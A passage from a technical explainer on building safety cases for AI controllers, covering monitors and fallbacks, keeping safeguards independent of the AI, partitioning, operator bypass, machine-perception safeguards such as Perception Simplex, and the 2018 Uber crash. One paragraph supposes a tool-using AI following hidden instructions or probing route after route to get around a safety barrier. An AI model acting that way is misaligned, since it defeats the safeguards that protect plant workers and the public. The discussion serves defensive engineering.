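A safer definition includes the choice of fallback. If *s*(*x*) is the fallback that the monitors select in condition *x*, then *x* is covered only if a monitor detects trouble there and *s*(*x*) can recover from there. ASTM separately requires the monitor to select a suitable fallback. The monitor may choose only among fallbacks that are available, meaning working and applicable to the situation. The engineers could satisfy these requirements by having the temperature monitor release the solvent whenever closing the valve would not be enough. They would also have to allow for delay, because the fallback has to recover from the state in which it takes over, which may be several degrees hotter than when the monitor raised the alarm.

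Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can deal with gaps in coverage by developing another monitor or fallback, or by forbidding operation in the uncovered conditions. ASTM requires that the system operate only within its computed coverage, so designers who choose the second option must enforce it. An interlock on the reactor could refuse to connect the network unless the recipe is on an approved list, the steam pressure is below the tested maximum and the solvent tank is full. ASTM notes that coverage can consist of separate regions. If it does, the interlock must also prevent the network from taking the reactor through the uncovered conditions between them, for example when it changes from one approved temperature range to another.

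The interlock has to keep checking conditions during a batch, because they can change after the start. If the solvent tank leaks while the reaction is giving off heat, the interlock can detect that the reactor is outside the conditions the safety case covers, but by then there may be too little solvent left for the only suitable fallback. The interlock therefore has to act while there is still enough to stop the reaction. Some conditions have no sensor. If an operator adds the wrong raw material, every reading may look normal until the vessel overheats, so the safety case has to rely on deliveries, labels and people for such conditions.

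| Claim | Evidence | Method | What the evidence leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's inputs are trustworthy | Calibration records and responses to failed sensors | Comparison of sensors, fault injection | Errors that affect every sensor in the same way |
| The monitor detects trouble | Alarms in all the conditions it has to cover | Bench tests, trials, simulation | Hazards that nobody thought to monitor |
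| It acts in time | Measured delays and the maximum heating rate | Timing tests in the worst conditions, threshold calculation | How the delays grow as parts age |
| The fallback recovers | Peak temperatures after the worst handovers, or a proof | Physical tests, simulation, reachability analysis, barrier functions | Whether the plant still matches the model |
| Switching is safe | Handovers after long standby and near the threshold | Handover tests, analysis of release conditions | Rare combinations of timing and state |
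| False alarms are tolerable | Alarm records and an analysis of the harm each intervention can do | Trial operation without authority, hazard analysis | How often the next network will approach the threshold |
| The system stays within its coverage | Refusal to connect the AI in forbidden conditions, and timely handover when conditions change | Interlock tests, fault injection | Changes that no sensor can detect |

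## How is it shown that the AI cannot disable the safeguard?

All the evidence about a trip, or about a monitor and its fallback, depends on the neural network being unable to stop them from working. The argument for the reactor with the trip included this claim as a goal but gave no evidence for it. Winther and Fredriksen count documenting this independence as part of the extra work that adding AI creates.

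Suppose the owner saves money by connecting the network and the trip to the same thermometer, and its reading sticks at 175 °C. The network keeps heating because its target is 180 °C, and the trip never acts because it also receives a reading of 175 °C. At full power the contents pass 220 °C after 90 seconds, although the network did not interfere with the trip.

### Non-interference and statistical independence

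Engineers use the word "independent" for two properties, and the shared thermometer shows the difference. Non-interference means that nothing the network does can change how the trip responds. Let *S*(*x*, *a*) be the trip's response when its thermometer reads *x* and the network does *a*. Non-interference requires that

*S*(*x*, *a*) = *S*(*x*, *a*′)

for every reading *x* and any two behaviours *a* and *a*′ of the network. The shared thermometer can satisfy this if the network only receives its readings. Statistical independence means that the network and the trip are no more likely to fail together than chance would predict:

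P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(trip fails).

The shared thermometer violates this because one fault causes both failures. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Separate thermometers do not guarantee that the failures are statistically independent either. Suppose one batch in 100 is unusually thick. In a thick batch, the network has a one in ten chance of overheating the vessel, because its training included few such batches. The trip also has a one in ten chance of acting too late, because heat reaches its thermometer slowly. In ordinary batches, both chances are one in 1,000. Averaged over all batches, each failure has a chance of about one in 500, so multiplying the two gives a double failure in one batch in 250,000. The true figure is about one in 10,000, because nearly all the double failures happen in thick batches.

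Software can have the same weakness. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company paper about its own AI system for engineering and operations, cites experience with digital control in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to design the copies differently. The paper also warns that a language model reviewing another model's decisions often has similar training and shares its blind spots.

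Engineers can show non-interference because it is a property of the design. The reactor has a limited number of wires, chips and settings, and engineers can check whether the network can reach the trip through each of them. No feasible amount of testing can confirm statistical independence, because it concerns how often rare events coincide. Bloomfield and Rushby add that difficult cases do not seem to become scarcer as engineers study more of them, but they accept that engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is missing. At the reactor, one such sign would be a trip thermometer that responds slowly in the same batches that the network handles badly.

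### Shared sensors and actuators

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, limits when a control system may use a safety device. According to the summary in Emerson Automation Experts' *Field Device Sharing Between Control and Safety Systems* (2011), the control system may not use the device if its failure would upset control and place a demand on the safety function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

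In an example from the consultancy Kenexis, one valve controls the flow out of a vessel and also closes when the level gets too low. If the valve sticks open and the inflow drops, the level falls, and the safety system cannot stop it because it needs the same valve. Kenexis warns that a casual justification is not good enough here, because the failure of one device can cause the accident. The same applies to the reactor's shared thermometer. If it freezes once in 200 years, the vessel overheats once in 200 years. With separate thermometers and a trip that fails on one demand in 1,000, the same fault would overheat the vessel once in 200,000 years, if the failures are independent.

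Some designers install three thermometers, share them with the controller, and let the trip act when any two read too high, so one frozen thermometer cannot block it. Kenexis describes a stricter reading of the standard that rules out this arrangement because no device used for control may be able to degrade the safety system. For the reactor, a separate thermometer of a different type probably costs less than the analysis needed to justify sharing. An assessor could check the wiring on site and ask for a test in which the controller's thermometer fails and the trip must still act.

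The trip's command must take priority at the actuator. The simplest way to ensure this is to put two switches in series between the electricity supply and the heater, one for the controller and one for the trip. Current flows only when both are closed, so the controller can interrupt the heating but cannot restore power the trip has cut. The trip's switch needs a small current to stay closed, so a broken wire also cuts the heat. The cooling valve has a spring that opens it when the trip removes the current holding it shut. To test the priority, engineers can keep commanding full heat and a closed cooling valve while they raise the temperature until the trip acts.

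### Less obvious shared parts

Shared sensors and switches appear on the plant's drawings, but other shared parts are easy to overlook. In a dependent-failure analysis, engineers list everything the safeguard shares with the AI's equipment. For each item, they ask how a single event could disable the safeguard, then either remove the item or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists general defences: different technologies, independent utilities, independent maintenance and test procedures, and physical separation. Part of the reactor's analysis might look like this.

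| Shared item | How it could disable the trip | Engineering answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A short circuit in the network's computer blows a common fuse | Separate supplies, and a trip that cuts the heat when it loses power | Tests that disconnect each supply at full heat |
| Clock | The trip waits for a time signal that stops or jumps backwards | A timer inside the trip | Tests with the signal stopped and set back |
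| Cabinet | The network's processors overheat the trip's electronics | Separate cabinets | Inspection, and temperatures measured with the processors at full load |
| Cooling water | The network opens other valves and the pressure drops below two bar | A reserved tank for the trip | Pressure measured with all other valves open |
| Technician | One faulty instrument puts both thermometers out of calibration | Different people and instruments | Maintenance records |

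As in the cooling water example, the network can disable the trip without any electrical connection to it, and each valve command may look normal. The network could also slow the stirrer so that the trip's thermometer sits in a cool part of the vessel. The formula for non-interference does not cover this, because it holds the thermometer's reading fixed. The original hazard analysis assumed the heater could do anything at any time, and engineers have to extend this assumption to everything else the network controls.

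The list may still be incomplete. In *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, Ladkin (2013) noted that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires an analysis to establish non-interference, and asked how anyone establishes that this analysis is done well. A second team can repeat the analysis without seeing the first list, and fault injection can reveal some omissions, but neither can show that the list is complete.

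### Sharing a computer

The reactor's trip can avoid sharing a computer because it is simple enough to work without software. Aircraft designers have stronger reasons to share, because every extra computer adds weight and needs power and cooling. Partitioning means dividing a computer's memory, devices and time among programs so that a fault in one cannot spread to another. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, Rushby (1999) sets the standard that a shared computer should contain faults as well as if each function had its own processor and all messages between functions travelled on dedicated lines.

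Spatial partitioning prevents one program from changing another program's code or private data, or from commanding that other program's devices. Usually, hardware checks every memory access against a table that only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft to the lack of such protection, which let data from a keyboard overflow into memory that belonged to a critical flight control function.

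Temporal partitioning guarantees each program its share of processor time and other shared resources. The kernel might reserve the first 20 milliseconds of every 100 for the monitor, interrupting the network mid-calculation if necessary. In the steam-heated reactor, which has no trip, the monitor has half a second to decide and operate the switch. If the network's use of the computer delayed the monitor by a further 2.5 seconds, the reactor's contents could warm by an extra 5 °C. With the trigger threshold at 178 °C, they could then reach 202 °C, above the safe limit of 200 °C.

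Reserving processor time does not fully solve this problem on a chip with several cores, because the network and the monitor can run on different cores and still compete for memory, cache and internal connections. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) calls these paths interference channels and warns that they can make a program take much longer than it would alone. For the more critical software, the FAA expects developers to identify these channels, verify the remedy for each one that matters, and show that total demand never exceeds the chip's capacity. It prefers tests on the final hardware to simulation, because manufacturers keep the chip's internal mechanisms secret. For the reactor, engineers could time the monitor while the network's core is idle, and again while a test program on that core uses as much memory as it can. The monitor should finish within its half second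 both times.

Partitioning does not protect either program if the shared processor fails. The switch therefore needs a separate timer that closes the steam valve when the monitor stops sending a regular signal. The kernel also becomes part of the safeguard, and the FAA advises developing such software at least as rigorously as the most critical program it protects.

An operating system's compliance with the avionics standard ARINC 653 is only part of the evidence. According to a specification quoted by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, compliance does not assure robust partitioning. Mathematical proof can help. DiVito (1998) wrote a formal model of partitioning for NASA, based on methods from computer security, and applied it to three designs. The designs were simplified versions of features in real systems, so such a proof would still need evidence that the actual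 computer matches the model. Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* that using multi-core processors in highly critical aerospace systems remains challenging.

### Networks, settings and attackers

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four ways to arrange control and safety systems. Air-gapped systems have separate equipment and networks. Interfaced systems exchange data over a simple link. Integrated systems have separate controllers on a common network, sometimes with one workstation for programming both. Common systems run control and safety functions in the same controller. The Association considers separation self-evident only for air-gapped and interfaced systems, but says plants increasingly use integrated ones.

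The network may have good reason to read the trip's thermometer, for example to check its own. A one-way data link provides the readings without letting the network send anything back. A light source on the trip's side sends the readings through an optical fibre to a detector on the network's side, which has no light source. An assessor can confirm this by inspecting the hardware. The network cannot request a lost reading again, so it has to tolerate gaps. A firewall, which filters messages in both directions, is weaker evidence of non-interference because a badly written rule can open a path to the trip.

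Anyone who can change the trip's settings can also disable it. If someone raises its threshold from 200 to 215 °C, the contents can peak at 223 °C even though the trip works as designed. The 61508 Association notes that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems, and that a shared workstation would normally have access protection to prevent accidental changes to the safety system. If engineers update the neural network every month, they have more opportunities to change the trip by accident. A separate workstation helps, and so does a key switch on the trip that physically blocks changes. The assessor can compare the installed settings with the approved ones and watch someone try to change the trip's settings with the key removed.

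*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes two ways an attacker could endanger a reactor. The attacker could stop a safety function from working, or could cause demands on it much more often than the safety analysis assumed, such as every day instead of once a year. This safety case already allows for the worst possible heater commands, and operators disconnect the network after a set number of trips, so an attacker who controls only the heater gains little. But if the AI's computer is connected to the rest of the plant, the attacker may also be able to reach the trip's settings.

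The AI component could take such a route itself if it is built on a general-purpose model with tools, which are programs that let the model run code, send messages or change files. Such a model might follow instructions hidden in a document it reads, or pursue its assigned goal in a way that nobody intended. Unlike a random fault, it can try one route after another to get around a barrier, so a barrier that has withstood years of random faults may still fail against it.

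The safety case therefore has to assume that the AI component will use every connection and permission it has. The AI component should have no account on the safety workstation and no means of sending data to the trip. Grosvenor and colleagues use a rules engine that can veto any consequential action before it reaches an actuator, and no expected benefit can outweigh the veto. The trip's series switch provides the same veto over the reactor's heater without software. An attack can also mean that overheating and trip failure are no longer statistically independent, because one intruder could overheat the vessel and disable the trip on the same day. Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a supplier's guide, argues for this reason that plants must consider that a cyber attack could start an accident.

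### Operators who bypass the safeguard

An operator can disable the trip with a short wire across its switch. The network can make this more likely without access to the trip, by triggering it so often that operators lose patience. Suppose the trip normally fails on one demand in 1,000. If operators bypass it for one eight-hour shift a year, it is disabled for about 0.09 per cent of the time, which nearly doubles the chance that it fails to work if needed at a random moment. The real effect would be worse, because operators are most likely to bypass the trip when the network keeps triggering it.

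The best remedy is to reduce unnecessary trips, for example by filtering the network's commands so that the temperature stays further below 200 °C. Technicians may still need to bypass the trip for maintenance. The plant can provide a bypass switch that requires a key, sounds an alarm and expires after a fixed time. The switch can also disconnect both the network and the heater, so that operators cannot use it to keep a batch running.

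An assessor should compare the bypass records with the trip records and make unannounced inspections, because people don't record unofficial bypass wires. HSE tells its inspectors to look for periodic testing that reveals dangerous hidden faults. For the reactor, each test should heat the trip's thermometer and confirm that the heater loses power. A test that checks only the trip's electronics would pass even with a bypass wire in place.

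## What if the safeguard needs machine perception?

The reactor's trip needs only a thermometer, but no single instrument can locate the people, vehicles and obstacles around a car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) produce raw data that software has to interpret, and the most capable software for this uses machine learning. The safeguard may therefore contain AI too, even if the engineers set out to keep the safety case free of claims about AI.

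Bloomfield and Rushby divide the AI in such a car into a perception system and an action system. The perception system builds a world model, a constantly updated record of the road layout and nearby objects. The action system uses this model to decide how to steer, accelerate and brake. Conventional software can check those decisions because engineers understand the physics of a moving car. But the check also needs a world model. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the check will approve a path that hits her, even if its calculations are correct.

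### A correct rule with a wrong world model

In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of checks called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

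*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most *a* until then, and afterwards brakes by at least *b*. The car in front brakes by at most *B*.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least

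15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres.

If the vehicle in front is a stopped lorry, *w* is zero and the rule requires 135 metres. But if the perception system reports that the lorry is moving at 30 metres per second, the monitor still accepts 79 metres, and the car gets 56 metres too close. If the perception system misses the lorry, the monitor has nothing to apply the rule to. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and similar proposals, which share the main system's world model and therefore its omissions.

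### Adding a second perception system

One remedy is to give the monitor its own perception, using either separate sensors or different software on the same sensors. The monitor's task can be simpler than the main system's. To predict how people will move, the main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian and detect which way each is looking. The monitor could treat both as unidentified objects and keep the car well away from them. This simpler system could plausibly be more trustworthy, but Bloomfield and Rushby say credible evidence for that is hard to provide. The two systems' models of the world will also disagree at times, and each disagreement may cause a false alarm.

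Another option is to combine several different perception systems into one world model, which the action system and the monitor then share. Such combinations are generally more reliable than the individual systems, but nobody can say by how much in a particular car. Some scenes are hard for every system, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened with a Cruise self-driving taxi. They call this arrangement weakly assurable, and tentatively associate weak assurance with failure rates of around one in a thousand.

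Bloomfield and Rushby also propose combining the data differently from most perception software, which works from sensor data towards a list of objects. The world model would predict what the sensors should report next, and then be corrected to reduce the prediction error. A large error would start a slower, more thorough analysis. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the data, the analysis might infer that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white lorry against bright clouds. The car could then change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this design but expect only weak assurance for its AI parts.

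In their judgment, strong assurance requires a backup beneath the AI-based layers that uses no machine learning for perception or action, such as emergency braking triggered by a simple radar. Those layers, like a nuclear plant's limitation system, then only have to keep demands on the backup tolerably rare.

| Arrangement | Bloomfield and Rushby's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor shares the AI's world model | Not assurable | An error in the model misleads both |
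| Monitor has its own learned perception | Not assurable | Neither world model is assured |
| Several perception systems feed one world model | Weakly assurable | Diversity helps by an unknown amount |
| Any of these with a conventional backup | Assurable | The backup does not depend on learned perception |

The last verdict depends on whether the backup covers the hazards and whether people will tolerate its interventions. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the problem of tolerance with a cardboard box on the road. The main system recognises the box and prepares to drive over it. The backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. An intermediate safety system, which also cannot identify the box, might avoid the hard braking by changing lanes earlier.

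### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo testing Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second), but never classified her as a pedestrian.

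| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
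| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It then predicted her path from how an object of the new type would normally move. For example, it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

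The car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up, but even within these limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

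Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture and its decision to remove the second operator from its test cars.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In the reactor, two switches in series determine which command has priority.

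Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. This suggests that a separate system with a much simpler task could have helped even though the main system had misinterpreted the scene. It does not prove that the braking would have saved her, because the manufacturer ran the simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors.

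Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Such changes correct the faults that investigators found but do not provide assurance for other scenes.

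### Several backups, each for a narrow condition

A single backup that works everywhere is difficult to design. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate, into much narrower micro-ODDs and building a separate conventional backup for each. They consider strong assurance feasible for emergency braking in a condition as narrow as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

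In dense traffic, the backup might be a forward radar that triggers the brakes. On an open highway, the backup could use cameras with conventional image processing to detect hazards further ahead and reduce speed early instead of braking hard. Keeping every backup active all the time might produce too many false alarms, so a selector activates only the one that suits the current conditions.

The selector then becomes part of the safeguard. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to need machine learning, but think its task is simple enough that careful training and testing might suffice. In their longer 2025 report, they say it might also work without AI. Either way, the safety case needs evidence about the moments when conditions change. A car that meets a stationary queue on a highway changes conditions within seconds, and if the selector switches late, the wrong backup stays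 active. Engineers could let neighbouring backups overlap, though this would cause some extra false alarms.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out in detail what a conventional backup can guarantee. Their survey of fatal crashes involving automated control found that the most common perception fault was failing to detect that an obstacle existed. They therefore paired a complete self-driving system with a simple lidar detector, which has to find a line on the road that the car must not cross, without needing to identify anything. The detector must not place an obstacle much further away than it really is. Placing it too close is safe, though it delays the car.

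The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the detector starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground, and calculates the slope from each measured point to the next one up. The slope is close to zero on a level road and nearly vertical on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector treats that point and everything above it as an obstacle. The researchers used the beam angles to calculate how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at each distance. For the lidar on one of Waymo's self-driving cars, this height was below half a metre throughout the 75-metre range.

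The safety layer compares these obstacles with the list from the learned perception system. If the list omits an obstacle that the car might hit in the time it needs to stop, the safety layer applies the brakes. For this to prevent a collision, the car must be able to stop within the distance *D* at which detection is guaranteed, less a small margin. With a delay *L* and braking *a*, the highest safe speed is

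*v* = √(*a*²*L*² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In the researchers' simulation, *a* was 7.5 metres per second squared, *L* was 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The safe speed was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour, with a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams were too widely spaced to guarantee detection of such a low object much beyond that stopping distance.

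The delay looks optimistic because the researchers' own worst-case measurements for the safety layer add up to 0.048 seconds, excluding the wait for the next lidar scan and the time the brakes need to respond. With a total delay of 0.15 seconds, the safe speed would fall to about 16.7 metres per second.

The guarantee holds only under several assumptions:

- The obstacle is stationary or moving away.
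- Every laser pulse that hits something solid returns a signal, which smoke, fog or a very dark or reflective surface can prevent.
- The obstacle is tall enough, and also wide enough, which means at least 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- The lidar detects a patch of ground in front of the obstacle. On Waymo's car, the roof lidar cannot do this within 6.7 metres, so closer obstacles need other sensors.
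- Data arrive on time.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The detector then groups the points and filters out noise, and a safety case would have to show that these steps never remove a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Among 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison found 7,402 adequate detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to one vehicle that the detector had split into several pieces, and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. This is encouraging, but the researchers who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the system. The count also includes the same vehicles in successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

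They also ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle ahead, at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs they deleted this vehicle from the learned system's output, and in another third they braked fully from the start. Below the safe speed, both groups had the same outcomes. Above it, the runs with the deleted vehicle had more collisions.

Perception Simplex acts only when the learned system misses an obstacle. In the researchers' example, a deer jumps in front of the car, and the safety layer brakes if the learned system fails to detect it. If the learned system then detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car hits the deer, because swerving might be worse and the safety layer cannot assess that. The researchers cite the Uber crash as motivation, but Uber's software tracked Herzberg until the impact and predicted her path wrongly, so a safety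 layer that checked only whether she had been detected would probably not have intervened. The guarantee also does not cover a person walking across the road.

### Synergistic Simplex

The simple detector has no lane information, so it can stop the car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary stops by passing information in both directions between the learned system and the safety layer.

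Before overriding an unsafe plan, the safety layer can send the obstacle's position to the learned system and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check as any other, the safety layer accepts it. Otherwise, it brakes. This does not require trust in the AI if the check is sound and braking is still possible when the new plan fails the check.

Passing information from the learned system to the safety layer does require trust. The learned system sends lane positions to the safety layer, which brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection works and does not depend on the obstacle detection that the safety layer checks. Under their proof, the safety layer can't use information that the learned obstacle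 detector relies on, because one fault could then cause errors in both detectors.

If lane detection and learned obstacle detection both fail, the new design is weaker than Perception Simplex. Let *p* be the chance that the lane fault causes an unsafe action by itself, *q* the chance that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and *r* the chance that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe action is then

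- *p* + *q* − *pq* without a safety layer
- *p* with Perception Simplex
- *p* + *qr*(1 − *p*) with Synergistic Simplex.

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, these chances are 60, 20 and 36 per cent. The researchers answer that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and that a self-driving car needs correct lane detection anyway. But a car that misses a parked lorry and also misplaces the lane boundary would brake under Perception Simplex, while it might only release the accelerator under Synergistic Simplex. In their test system, one neural network produces both outputs from the same sensor data, so a scene that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other. The safety case would therefore need a claim about how well the AI detects lanes.

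Small-scale experiments show the benefit. The researchers placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane on a simulated street without traffic and made the learned system ignore it. The learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while both safety designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a different simulator, requests for a new plan let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. The researchers tested the two directions of communication only separately.

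### Are lidar, radar and simple rules enough?

Winther and Fredriksen suggested that lidar or radar with rule-based logic could prevent a car's collisions. Perception Simplex makes the suggestion credible for stationary obstacles in clear weather at moderate speed, but its coverage shrinks quickly outside those conditions. Perception Simplex gives a rule of thumb that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth. The simulated lidar would then reach 10 metres, and the safe speed would fall to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog reduces the range to a hundredth, or one metre, which is too short for the detector to find even the ground ahead. Radar works better in fog, but engineers would have to work out separately what it can guarantee.

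People who move are a harder problem. At 17.7 metres per second, the car in the simulation needs about 2.4 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 3.5 metres in that time. To guarantee that the car avoids anyone who might step into the road, a safeguard would have to brake for everybody within about 3.5 metres of the car's path, so on a city street it would brake constantly. To brake less often, it would have to predict who is about to cross, which again requires rich perception.

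Braking also does not address every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and tests in which emergency braking did not prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They also cite reports from San Francisco of dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, so a stopped car can still cause harm. However, they note an argument that the exact cause matters little in the last second before a collision, because the only useful responses are braking and swerving. This is reasonable for choosing a response, but the safeguard still has to detect the danger in time.

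Simple sensors and rules therefore work better as the last layer of a car's defences than as the only one. They would be enough on their own for a vehicle that is slow enough to stop within a short distance and operates where an unnecessary stop harms nobody.

### Changing the task

Engineers can often create such conditions. Suppose the owner of the reactor buys a self-driving cart to carry drums along a corridor that people also use. The cart travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to respond and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It stops within 1.2 seconds and 1.05 metres, while a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.9 metres. A laser scanner with a fixed rule can stop the cart for anything within 3 metres ahead, plus a margin for measurement error, without identifying what it is. A false alarm delays the cart by a few seconds.

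For a shuttle bus on a segregated track, the safety case has to show that people stay off the track, rather than that the bus detects them. A switch on each gate can stop the bus when somebody opens the gate, and the switches are easy to test. But they don't detect a person who has climbed the fence, so the case also needs evidence about how high the fence is, how it is inspected, and how often people get over it.

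Road rules can also make perception easier without separating the traffic. Bansal and colleagues imagine a rule that every vehicle and structure on the road must exceed a minimum height. Engineers could then calculate the distance within which the detector is certain to find them, and set the speed limit accordingly. The rule would not cover a fallen cyclist or a child lying in the road.

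## How can the accident risk be bounded without a failure rate for the AI?

A safety case that makes no claim about the AI's failure rate can still depend on that rate, because a worse AI places more demands on its safeguard. For the reactor with a trip, the goal was for the contents to exceed 220 °C less than once in 100,000 years. The engineers did not set values for the fraction of demands on which the trip fails or the number of demands a year. How much harm a poor network can do depends partly on why the trip fails.

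### Hidden faults in the trip

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the trip develops a dangerous hidden fault 0.002 times a year on average, or once in 500 years. Technicians test it once a year and repair any fault they find. Demands arrive at random, *D* times a year on average. If a fault appears when a fraction *s* of the year remains before the next test, the chance of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−*Ds*). The fault is equally likely to appear at any point in the year, so averaging over *s* from 0 to 1 gives

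accidents a year = 0.002 × [1 − (1 − e^(−*D*)) / *D*].

This is about 0.0001 accidents a year with one demand every ten years, and about 0.0018 with ten demands a year. Making demands 100 times as frequent makes accidents only about 19 times as frequent.

The total accident rate cannot exceed 0.002 per year, the rate at which the trip fails, because every accident needs a new fault in the trip. Once the trip has a fault, the next demand causes the accident and the plant stops. Even a network that overheated the reactor every hour would burst the vessel only about once in 500 years. This limit requires no claim about the AI, but it is 200 times the goal. To meet the goal with yearly tests, demands on the trip must occur no more than once a century. Monthly tests find faults sooner and would allow slightly more than one demand in ten years.

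The formula assumes that tests find every hidden fault, that a trip without a fault always works, and that demands arrive independently of each other and of the trip's condition. It also assumes that demands do not damage the trip. If the cooling valve wears each time it opens, a network that triggers the trip often will also raise the fault rate, and 0.002 will no longer be an upper bound.

### Flaws in the design

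A trip without any broken part can still fail because of its design. Suppose its thermometer responds too slowly in unusually thick batches. The yearly test uses a thin, harmless liquid, so it never reveals the problem. If the flaw defeats the trip on a fixed fraction *q* of demands, then

accidents a year = *q* × *D*,

and accidents grow in proportion to demands until somebody finds the flaw. The table compares the two causes, with *q* set to one in 1,000.

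| Demands a year | Accidents a year from hidden faults | Accidents a year from the design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.0020 | 0.052 |

When demands are rare, the cause of a trip's failure makes no difference to the accident rate. With weekly demands, the design flaw causes an accident about once in 20 years and hidden faults cause one about once in 500 years. Engineers therefore need to know why a trip fails as well as how often. A real trip can have both problems, and its accident rate is then roughly the sum of the rates in the two columns.

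Design faults are a particular concern for a software monitor, because software does not wear out. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) therefore multiply the demand rate by the chance of failure on each demand. They leave out hardware failures, which they consider better understood and less important than design faults.

### Does safety stay "as before"?

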